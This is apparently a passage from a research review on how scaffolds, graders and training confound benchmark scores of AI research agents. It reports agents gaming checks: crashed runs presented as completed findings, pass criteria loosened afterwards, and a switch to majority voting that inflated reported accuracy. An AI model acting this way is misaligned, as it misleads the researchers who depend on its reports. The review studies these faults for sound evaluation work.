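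Four papers report relevant ablations. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) and *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that write machine learning papers. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for open problems in mathematics. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents Beaver, which collects findings from clinical papers in a table. The results differ, largely because the researchers changed different things.

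| System | Change | Cases | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | A fixed cycle instead of a model's choice of activity | One problem, one submission per version | One model, and a separate human grade |
| Beaver | No stages, and no instructions for each stage | 23 papers, three runs | Comparison with experts' records |
| YouRA | Simple checks instead of a second model that manages the stages | Ten tasks with each of three models | Four models |
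| The Agentic Scientist | No sharing of results between parallel workers | One task, three runs per version | Automatic accuracy score |

### A fixed order in place of the model's choice

PACE comes closest to isolating the effect of the order of work. The question may change during work on an open problem, because a conjecture can turn out to be false or to need an extra condition. In PACE, a model called the director uses recent results to choose the next activity, such as searching the literature, refining the conjecture, planning a proof, closing a single gap or writing out the whole argument. Two further model reviews check whether a finished proof is correct and whether it answers the original question.

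In the ablation, Miao and colleagues replaced the director's choice of the next step with a fixed cycle of survey, conjecture refinement, research, planning, full proof and verification. In the audit's terms, that choice moved from Model to Code. The model still chose how to carry out each activity, and the system kept its memory and final checks. The cycle has no separate activity for closing single gaps, so the model did that work in the research step.

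All of PACE's workflow ablations used the same problem, on how quickly an algorithm can minimise a class of functions whose curvature can grow very large. GPT-6 Astra graded each result from 0 to 7, and the paper also gives a human grade on the same scale.

| Version of PACE | Model's grade | Human grade | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7 | 6 | 18.5 |
| Fixed prompts instead of prompts composed for the task | 6 | 5 | 14.7 |
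| Fixed order of activities | 6 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Solver and critic instead of conjecture refinement | 5 | 3 | 20.6 |
| Each activity at most once | 3 | 3 | 8.0 |
| No rechecking of earlier results after a revision | 3 | 2 | 14.3 |

The fixed-order version scored one point lower than the full system by the model's grade and two points lower by the human grade. As on MLE-bench, a capable model (here GPT-5.6 Sol) did better when it chose the order itself. But the evidence is weak, because each version produced only one graded submission and the fixed-order run used 26% fewer tokens than the full system. The full system's 7 is also the top of the scale, and the same judge gave PACE scores from 3 to 7 across the benchmark's six open problems. A second run of the full system might have scored a 6 with no change in its design.

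Beaver's result suggests the opposite. The agent reads whole papers on trials of Alzheimer's treatments and fills in a table with 20 attributes per row, including the outcome measured, its unit and its value. A fixed workflow splits this task into four stages, from facts about the whole paper to results for single groups of patients. Within each stage, the agent follows written instructions for preparing the documents, finding the evidence, reading tables and figures, extracting and converting values, and reviewing the output.

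Zhang and Liu match the system's rows with those of expert curators, score each attribute from 0 to 1 and average over the experts' rows. A number earns

max(0, 1 − |predicted − expert| / |expert|),

so a value that is 10% off earns 0.9. Rows that the system missed lower the average, but extra rows cost nothing. On a scale of 0 to 100, the full system scored 81.0 and the version without stages 60.5, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.4 over three runs. Copilot CLI, the general coding scaffold underneath Beaver, scored 57.4 by itself with the same model, GPT-5.4.

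Removing the stages let the model decide what to extract first and when to move on, but it also removed the written instructions and weakened the tuning of the scaffold. Before the final test, an automated loop revised Beaver over 34 iterations. In each, it found the stage that did worst on a set of development papers, tried changes to that stage and kept those that helped. Without stages, the loop had no way to isolate the part of the work that was failing. The drop of 20.5 points therefore combines the effects of losing the fixed order, the better instructions and the better-aimed tuning. Both versions used similar amounts of computing, at 743 million tokens with stages and 700 million without.

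The 23 test papers include the eight development papers, but that overlap probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If every paper counted equally, and the version without stages did about as well on those eight as on the rest, perfect scores on them would add only about 14 points. Papers with more rows count for more, however, so the effect could be larger.

Schluntz and Zhang at Anthropic advise using fixed workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, which could reconcile PACE and Beaver. An agent needs the same facts from every trial paper in much the same order, because a measured value means little until the agent knows which patients it describes. Nobody can list the steps for solving an open mathematical problem beforehand. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one study for each kind of task.

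### A second model in charge of the stages

YouRA takes a research topic through ten stages, from choosing a question to checking the manuscript against the results. A Claude model does the research. GPT-5.2 controls the run from a separate conversation, where it receives only a short summary of the project's state and the latest output. It decides whether to continue to the next stage, repair the current work, redesign the hypothesis or go back and choose a new question.

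Woo and colleagues removed this controller and moved its decisions into the research session as "simple artifact checks". They ran both versions with each of three Claude models on ten tasks from MLR-Bench, a benchmark based on machine learning workshop topics. Four other models graded the papers from 1 to 10.

| Model doing the research | Full system | Without the controller | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
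| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.20 | 2.38 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.45 | 3.25 | 1.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.05 | 4.70 | 0.35 |

The average drop was 1.12 points, and it remained significant after a correction for testing four ablations (p = 0.003). The full system scored higher in 22 of the 30 model-task pairs, lower in six, and the same in two.

The controller is a model, and both versions kept the stages, so this result doesn't show that a program should control them. The change moved decisions about when to end a stage, go back or stop from one model's judgement to simple checks inside another model's session, which may even have made control more mechanical. It also removed the second opinion of a different model and a conversation free of code and error messages. A version with a second copy of Claude as the controller would have helped to separate these effects, but the ablations don't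 include one.

The drop was smallest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three models. Woo and colleagues conclude that a stronger model partly makes up for a missing component. This resembles the MLE-bench results, where only the weakest model gained from a fixed workflow, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

Another of their ablations tested whether returning to earlier stages helps. In 30 runs, the full system abandoned a failed hypothesis 86 times, and in 81 of these cases it went back to choosing a research question. The AI Scientist's stages don't allow this. When the researchers disabled redesigns and restarts, the average grade fell by 0.87 points. The full system was better in only 17 of the 30 pairs and worse in 11, so the average drop depends on large differences in some pairs. The ablation also stopped the system from using its records of past failures,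 which may have helped later attempts even without a restart.

The Agentic Scientist is Sakana AI's successor to its earlier system, The AI Scientist. In their abstract, Lange and colleagues write that their ablations suggest reliable autonomy depends on "the cross-agent orchestration layer" as well as on the model. A run passes through a fixed sequence of investigation, further experiments on the best program, and paper writing. None of the ablations they present for this claim removes any of these stages.

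The experiment varied the number of parallel workers and whether they shared their conclusions. In the audit's terms, turning off sharing changes what is passed on, but code makes that decision in both versions. The test task was to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems. With sharing, the search went faster and the weaker worker caught up, but the final best scores did not differ significantly. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, and four workers brought no further gain. These results support a claim about search speed. Because the search tried to raise an automatically computed accuracy score, they belong with the evidence from MLE-bench rather than with evidence about writing papers.

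In a larger comparison in the same paper, Lange and colleagues ran 70 campaigns to produce manuscripts, covering five research tasks with 14 pairings of a model and a coding scaffold such as Codex or Claude Code. They graded the manuscripts with The AI Scientist's automated reviewer and found that the model mattered more than the coding scaffold. Every campaign went through the same outer stages, so this comparison does not measure what the stages contribute.

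### Enforcing a check without fixing the order

An enforced check requires an agent to complete a particular step but, unlike a fixed order, doesn't determine what the agent does next. In the leaf-photograph project, a program could reject any report submitted before the agent has searched the test images for copies of training images. The model could still run that search at any point before submitting the report and choose the order of its other work. A similar check would have caught the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist's highest-scoring workshop paper.

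PACE has an ablation of each kind. When the agent revises its conjecture, a lemma it proved earlier remains true but may no longer apply. The full system records what each result depends on and requires the affected results to be reviewed again before the agent relies on them. In the full system's run on the test problem, the agent proved a bound on the curvature within a certain distance of the minimum, then made the conjecture more precise. The review found that the bound was useful only if the algorithm never left that region, so proving that became the next step.

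Without this rechecking, the grades fell from 7 and 6 to 3 and 2. The version with a fixed order used slightly fewer tokens and still got 6 and 4. On this problem, removing one check lowered the grades more than fixing the order did. This is the most direct evidence for treating rechecking and task order separately, although it comes from single submissions. The two are also not fully separate, because a failed recheck gives the director a new task and so affects the order of the work.

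The judges' comments on YouRA fit the same explanation. In papers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced without the controller, the judges repeatedly found crashed runs reported as completed findings, tests whose pass criteria had been loosened afterwards, and experiments far smaller than planned. Preventing these faults required a person or program to reject the flawed work, and reordering the stages would not have done that.

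A check can only enforce what its author thought of. In The Agentic Scientist, one agent writes a hypothesis and a list of criteria before each experiment, and a second agent has to satisfy them. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent switched from scoring one answer from the trained model to taking a majority vote over several, which raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. Neither the task description nor the initial criteria required a fixed evaluation, so the programs passed, and the researchers discovered the change only when they audited the runs by hand.

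### Developers' ablations and model judges

In all four papers, the developers tested their own design. Even honest tests of this kind tend to exaggerate the value of each part, because the system was designed around that part and nobody adapts it to work without it. Woo and colleagues also ran MLR-Agent, the scaffold supplied with the benchmark, which has no controller like YouRA's. It scored 3.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.62 with Claude Opus 4.5, better than YouRA without its controller both times. The loss from removing a part is therefore a poor estimate of what the part would add to a scaffold built to work without it. None of the four papers compares its stages with a plain agent loop that has the same tools, checks and budget.

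Model judges might also reward papers for looking orderly, with every hypothesis listed and given a verdict. YouRA's grades offer some evidence against this. The judges received the code, results and logs along with each paper, shortened where they were too long. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing the controller lowered the average grade for soundness by 1.73 points and the grade for clarity by only 0.28. If the judges had mainly rewarded neat presentation, clarity should have fallen further. But no person graded the papers from the ablations. People did check 270 hallucinations that model judges had flagged in papers from the full YouRA and two other systems, and confirmed 75% of them.

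The PACE results are more concerning, because the model judge scored five of the six versions higher than the human assessment did and agreed with it on the other. Its score was one point higher for the full system and two points higher for the fixed-order version, so its grades alone would have halved the apparent loss in score from fixing the order. Miao and colleagues describe the fixed-order version's proof as fairly broad in coverage but with gaps in its justification. The model judge may have given credit for coverage and overlooked the gaps, but ordinary disagreement over a single proof could also explain the pattern.

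In The Agentic Scientist's 70 campaigns, the automated reviewer's scores correlated only loosely with measured final task performance. The correlation was 0.44 after Lange and colleagues ranked the campaigns within each task. For one of the five tasks, designing a learned optimizer, there was little relation.

A judge's preferences can't explain Beaver's drop, because the scoring compares values with experts' records. But the scoring doesn't penalise extra rows that are wrong, so it favours any workflow that makes the agent write more rows. On one paper, Beaver produced 80 rows covering each patient visit, while the best baseline produced 15 covering only the last visit. Beaver's rows matched the layout of the experts' table, but its score would have been just as high if it had added 80 wrong rows.

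## Ruling out other explanations and reporting the result

When a score rises after a change of model or workflow, the cause may be something else that changed at the same time. The table lists eight such causes, with a sign of each and a remedy.

| Other explanation | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal computing or time | One side's logs contain more tokens, calls or hours | Set equal limits and publish scores at several budgets |
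| Best-of-many selection | There are more attempts than scored results, or the hidden test score picks the winner | Score the one result the system submits and state the number of attempts |
| Human filtering | People saw the outputs before grading | Publish the counts before and after each choice, or grade a random draw |
| Changes between scaffold versions | The runs have different dates or code versions | Fix the version, or rerun one unchanged model in both |
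| Too few seeds | Repeat runs differ about as much as the systems do | Add runs and publish each result |
| Unequal tuning effort | One side has custom prompts or settings | Give both sides the same number of tuning rounds on separate tasks |
| Examples that overlap the test set | Test tasks or answers appear in the scaffold's prompts or files | Replace the examples and rerun |
| Faulty grading | A forged answer scores well, or some runs never reached the grader | Grade submissions of known quality and state the share of runs graded |

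### Budgets, selection and people

Even when two setups have the same limit on one part of a run, one may do more work in another part. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested whether two coding models repair more software bugs if they write a plan first. The planning step raised their scores by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, but it also gave the models an extra turn to study the problem. A control with the same extra turn and no instruction to plan would separate the effect of planning from the effect of the extra turn.

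A comparison at one compute budget may not hold at another, because more compute doesn't always help. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that one model's medal rate rose as the turn limit increased to 30, then fell because the history no longer fit in the context window.

Published costs can also be wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) recalculated costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from its stored logs. When one layer of software passes a model call to another, both layers may log the same response, and the leaderboard's code counted both entries. The published cost was exactly double the real one in 70 of 134 runs (in one case, $149.98 instead of $74.99) and correct in 46.

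The cost doubling depends on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can look like a difference in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price on this leaderboard, so any doubled costs in their data would have shifted their estimates. But doubling can't explain their most striking cases, in which a specialist scaffold matched the general one at about a hundredth of the price.

Choosing the best of several classifiers can raise the score through luck alone. Suppose eight leaf classifiers all have a true accuracy of 85%, and chance moves each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the eight measured accuracies will then be about 86.4% on average. A fresh test will give about 85% if the winner was chosen on validation data, but the extra 1.4 points will stay in the published result if it was chosen on the hidden test data.

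Selecting attempts by their hidden scores can also find one that really is better but that the system could not have identified itself. The 34.1% medal rate for o1-preview with eight attempts counts a competition if any attempt earned a medal, although an entrant without the hidden answers would not know which one to submit. Malena's selection loss came from the same problem. When a system picks its own best result, the score is legitimate, but for a fair comparison the other system needs as many attempts.

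Human filtering raises the same problem with a person as the selector, as with The AI Scientist's workshop papers.

### Versions, seeds and tuning

A scaffold's code can change while its name stays the same, as may have happened with the repeat epam-ai-run entries on SWE-bench Verified. Grading code can change too, and τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, lets developers regrade saved runs with newer code. When Yangze Liu regraded 800 saved runs on airline tasks, 77 results flipped and two models changed places. On telecom tasks, the regrading code misread the setup of four sets of runs and left out some of the tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, without any warning that the results were invalid. A benchmark that changes its grader should publish old and new grades for the same saved runs.

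*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, by Yonghong Zhang and co-workers, gives an example of why one task needs many seeds. The agent had to fetch pages of records from a data service and remove duplicates, and GPT-4o succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. It always began by requesting page 0, although the pages started at 1. In the successful runs, it tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the failed runs, it kept repeating the same request and submitted no data. At that success rate, a study with three runs would have a 10% chance of recording three successes and a 15% chance of recording three failures.

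An average can hide a failed run. Over 50 runs on five tasks, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's scored 0.787. Someone who needs every run to work might reasonably prefer Haiku.

Unequal tuning is harder to detect because developers rarely publish how many prompts they tried. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the set-ups for several published scores. On τ-bench's airline tasks, one score for Claude Opus 4.1 came from a prompt that also told the model to make better use of its reasoning. A score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an added instruction about a planning tool. These additions are sensible, but comparing the results with an untuned competitor's would credit the model with its developers' work on the prompt. Testing the finished scaffold with a model that nobody tuned it for can reveal the problem. Zhang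 and colleagues cite a coding scaffold that was tuned around one model and scored lower with another.

### Overlapping examples and ungraded runs

The overlap in τ-bench's worked-example scaffold was found on the airline tasks, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers withdrew their results for that scaffold. Yonghong Zhang's team used the same scaffold on retail tasks, where nobody has reported an overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by three tasks out of 15 with the worked examples and by one task in the standard scaffold. The team advises readers to consider the overlap when interpreting the larger gap.

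Checking for overlap means searching the prompts, the example files and anything else the agent can open. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists access to the answers and contamination as separate checklist items. SWE-bench Verified passes the first because the agent can't reach the answers, but fails the second because its documentation describes no measures against contamination.

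Faulty grading can look like a scaffold effect. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general scaffold trailed a benchmark-specific scaffold by 13 points across nine models. Yangze Liu found that the grader had graded 98% of the benchmark-specific scaffold's runs but only 51% of the general one's. The benchmark grades a run only when the agent calls a closing tool or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general scaffold often ended its run with a message instead, so the run went ungraded and the leaderboard recorded it as a failure.

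Grading the missing runs raised the general scaffold's success rate from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the overall gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, which count as passed if the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. But in all 23 newly passed runs on those tasks, the agent had made the required change, so the leaderboard had counted completed tasks as failures.

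### Stripping a scaffold away

Yonghong Zhang's team found that the scaffold in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, did the work and that the grader did not check it. In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes returns errors, duplicates or rows of totals. On its published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model averaged 96.8.

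The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The grader checked the format of the submission and the agent's account of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.987 to both the correct records and invented ones, and 0.648 to an empty file with a tidy report.

To separate the two faults, the team defined three levels of scaffolding.

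- At **L0**, the program makes all the important decisions and the model fills in a few blanks.
- At **L1**, the program fetches the pages and writes the file, and the model decides whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At **L2**, the model does everything, with the same three tools as before.

They also wrote a new grader that compares the submitted records with the true ones. It uses the F₁ score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of submitted records that are correct and *R* is the share of true records that the agent submitted. They then ran seven models at L0 and L2, five times each on one task, and scored every run with both graders. The models differed only at L2. At L0, all seven submitted identical files, which scored 0.987 with the old grader and 1.000 with the new one.

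| Model at L2 | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Fixing only the grader would have left every model tied, because the scaffold would still have done the tasks for them. Removing only the scaffold would have produced misleading differences, such as a score of 0.523 for Llama's worthless submissions. In a larger experiment at L2 with the new grader, eight models' average scores over five tasks ranged from 0.000 to 0.974.

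The team turns this into a condition for any claim about a model. Let *D*(claimed) be the set of decisions that a benchmark is claimed to test, and *D*(model) the set that its scaffold leaves to the model. Every decision in *D*(claimed) must also be in *D*(model), which the audit of the seven decisions supplies. The model's choices must also vary and affect the result. At L1, the models never chose to skip in 120 runs, so that level couldn't measure how well they chose.

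Removing parts of a scaffold can add new difficulties. At L2, the model has to type out every cleaned record in its submission, at about 54 tokens each. One task has 750 records, and most models had a limit of 6,000 output tokens, enough for about 111 records. Even a flawless model would have a recall *R* of 0.15 and an F₁ of 0.26. The team excluded this task from the main results, but having to type out records probably also affected the weakest models on other tasks. Llama fetched about 83% of the records at L1 and submitted none at L2. Before attributing a low score to poor decisions, an evaluator should check that a perfect score is still possible with the reduced scaffold.

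To see how common these faults are, the team classified the graders of nine benchmarks. Only their own benchmark relied purely on format and self-report. Another used a language model as its judge, and most of the rest compared outcomes with the right answer. So far, a scaffold has been fully removed only on ComtradeBench, with one narrow kind of task.

### When training puts the scaffold into the model

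Removing a scaffold does not isolate the model's contribution if developers have trained the model on records produced with one. The model may then follow the scaffold's workflow even when no code or prompt requires it.

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3 models for machine learning engineering. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's run records on 60 tasks. In their own method, SandMLE, the model learns by reinforcement on 848 synthetic tasks. Each synthetic task has only 50 to 200 data samples, which cuts the average time to run a script from 196 seconds to 14. The reward rises in steps, from producing a valid file to beating successive medal thresholds.

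The reinforcement training took place in ReAct, a plain agent loop. Imitation also seemed to work in that loop, where it raised the 30-billion-parameter model's rate of valid submissions on MLE-bench Lite from 68.2% to 77.3%. The researchers then tested the models in other scaffolds on MLE-Dojo, a collection of 62 Kaggle tasks. The table gives the percentage of valid submissions.

| Model and scaffold | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
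|---|---|---|---|
| 14B in MLE-Agent | 27.4 | 3.2 | 40.3 |
| 14B in AIDE | 74.2 | 62.9 | 75.8 |
| 30B in MLE-Agent | 71.0 | 17.7 | 83.9 |
| 30B in AIDE | 59.7 | 66.1 | 77.4 |

In MLE-Agent, the scaffold supplied with MLE-Dojo, both imitation-trained models did far worse than before training, while the reinforcement-trained models improved. The 30B imitation-trained model had no such large drop in AIDE, another scaffold unfamiliar to it. In AIDE, a model writes one complete script at a time, so its performance there may depend less on how it learned to use tools over many turns.

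The comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement itself made the difference. The two methods used different tasks, and the reinforcement-trained models saw 14 times as many, so the greater variety may explain why they held up. Their gains also didn't always carry over to another scaffold. On MLE-bench Lite, reinforcement doubled the 30B model's medal rate in ReAct, from 13.6% to 27.3%, but in AIDE the rate was 13.6% before and after. Because ReAct has no fixed stages, the results concern dependence on a scaffold's conventions, not on a fixed order of work.

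Software engineering has similar cases. Thangarajah and colleagues tested open models that had already been trained for coding, along with the original models, on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-Lego and Nebius models had been trained on records from OpenHands. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
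| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Both trained models' scores vary more between scaffolds, in percentage points, than the originals' do. But Nebius beats its original in every scaffold, and SWE-Lego does so in all but OpenCode, which could not read the model's tool requests. The trained models' OpenHands scores also come from their developers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the drop.

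Training in more than one scaffold helps only partly. *Orchard* (2026) describes a coding model trained on 107,000 records that two teacher models produced in two scaffolds. The model's score still dropped substantially in Kimi-CLI, a scaffold not used in its training.

### Whether learned integration belongs to the model

There is a good case for giving the model full credit. A model is its trained weights, however they were produced, and all of its abilities come from data and rewards that people chose. A researcher whose supervisor taught her to train a baseline first still makes that decision herself when she works alone. An audit of the run would also support this, since no program or prompt dictates the model's next step.

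However, the audit covers only the current scaffold, and the model may have learned the decision from an earlier one. If people set the order of the stages, ran a strong model through them and trained a second model on the records, the second model might repeat that order whether or not it suits the task. Its score in a plain agent loop would then partly measure the original designers' workflow, and would poorly predict what the model does on a project that needs a different order.

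Thangarajah and colleagues take a position between these. They argue that all four of their scaffolds share the same basic loop of acting and observing, so a model that works in one is capable of working in the others and lacks only familiarity with their planning conventions. This is plausible for skills such as repairing code but less convincing for integration, because a model that can order its work only in a familiar scaffold has a narrower ability than one that can do so in any scaffold.

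Integration should count as the model's own to the extent that it transfers to unfamiliar scaffolds, because predicting what the model will do depends on how far the habit extends, not on where it came from.

1. Run the model before and after training in the training scaffold and in at least two others that the training data left out. One of these should be a plain agent loop.
2. Count malformed tool requests and repair the format where possible, so that a missing tag doesn't pass for bad judgement.
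3. Calculate how much of the gain survives, as (trained score − original score) in the new scaffold, divided by the same difference in the training scaffold.
4. Include tasks on which the usual order is wrong. In the leaf project, the test could supply a finished baseline, or hide copies of test images in the training data. A model that retrains the baseline anyway, or never returns to the data split, has probably learned a routine.

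By the third step's measure, Nebius kept 78% of its gain in Claude Code and 26% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's gain in mini-SWE-agent was 125% of its original gain, but in OpenCode it had a loss equal to 42% of that gain, which is why the format check comes first. The ratio is unreliable when the original gain is small.

MLExpert also passes the part of this test that Du and colleagues ran. They trained it on 636 records from stronger models, many of which were cut off near the best submission so that it would not learn from later mistakes, and then used reinforcement learning in their own scaffold. When it was run in Claude Code instead, it kept 78% of its medal-rate gain. It also clearly beat the published result on five of ten scientific tasks from NatureBench in Claude Code, while the original model did so on none. This is good evidence that the training did more than fit the model to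 one scaffold. However, both scaffolds let the model choose the order of work, and neither benchmark was designed to make a learned order fail.

### The case for mandatory disclosure

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers can't use scores on long tasks to compare models unless the developers disclose the scaffold. They want every benchmark entry to include a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card would record details such as time limits, the format of error messages, how the scaffold shortens the history, when it retries, and where a person must approve an action. To compare models, researchers would either run them all in one stated scaffold or test at least two models in at least two scaffolds.

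They mainly argue that, for models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. They tested this with three models and three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one added retries, clearer error messages and a compressed history, and the full one added self-checking and recovery from mistakes.

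| Problems solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The scaffolds account for 88% of the variance among these nine scores and the models for 3%. Greater token use doesn't explain the gain, since all three models used fewer tokens in the full scaffold than in the minimal one. GPT-5.4's use fell from 18.9 million to 10.0 million. Repeat runs differed by at most one point.

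The size of the effect depends on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds to differ in quality, and both choices tend to increase the share of variation attributed to the scaffold. Three of the six reversals they count in the ranking of pairs of models depend on a lead of half a point, or one problem in 200 attempts. In a broader comparison, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and co-authors tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Among closed-source models, they found that the choice of model explained more of the variation than agent design did.

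The case for disclosing the scaffold still holds, because its effect is large in some studies and small in others. A reader needs to know which scaffold produced a score before deciding how much the model matters.

A more serious objection is that people use whole systems. A company that buys a research agent gets the model and scaffold together, and may care only whether the agent works and what it costs. On this view, measuring their contributions separately is pointless. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment but reply that a ranking of models is a different claim, which requires separating the model's contribution from the rest of the system's.

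Their reply is right, and even the buyer can use some of the information. Without the scaffold's version and budget, she can't tell whether the product is the system that earned the score. If she later replaces the model, the old score won't predict the new one. But a buyer who will use the system exactly as tested doesn't need a crossed comparison, and it would be unreasonable to demand one from every developer. Disclosure should be compulsory for any published score, but further experiments should be required only for claims that go beyond the system.

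Even with disclosure, developers can pick the scaffold that makes their model look good, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Companies may also refuse to publish code that gives them an advantage, in which case an independent evaluator could run the plain-loop comparison without seeing that code.

### What to report

The Harness Card describes the scaffold well, but a claim about the model's contribution also needs information about selection, people and training. A report should contain the following.

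- **The decision table** from the audit, with a label for each of the seven decisions.
- **The versions** of the scaffold, model, prompts and grader, with the model's reasoning setting and any known training on records from this scaffold.
- **The budget**, as both the limit and the actual use of time, tokens, money and attempts.
- **The selection rule**, with the number of candidates and the data used to choose among them.
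- **Human interventions**, including choices made before, during and after the run, and the number of tuning rounds.
- **At least one plain-loop result** for the same model, with the same tasks, tools and budget.
- **The spread over repeat runs** and the share of runs that the grader scored.
- **A claim that matches the comparison.**

The last item can follow a simple pattern. The examples use the invented scores for a weak and a strong model in a plain loop and a pipeline.

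| What the researchers ran | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| The strong model in the pipeline | "This system scored 55." |
| Both models in the pipeline | "In this pipeline, the strong model scored 25 points more than the weak one." |
| The strong model in both scaffolds | "The pipeline added 5 points for this model, compared with a plain agent loop." |
| Both models in both scaffolds | "The strong model scored higher in both scaffolds, and the pipeline helped the weak model more." |
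| The strong model in a plain loop, with an audit | "The model chose the order of its own work and scored 50." |

If the strong model's developers had trained it on the pipeline's run records, the last claim would also need to include that fact and the model's score in a scaffold it had never seen.
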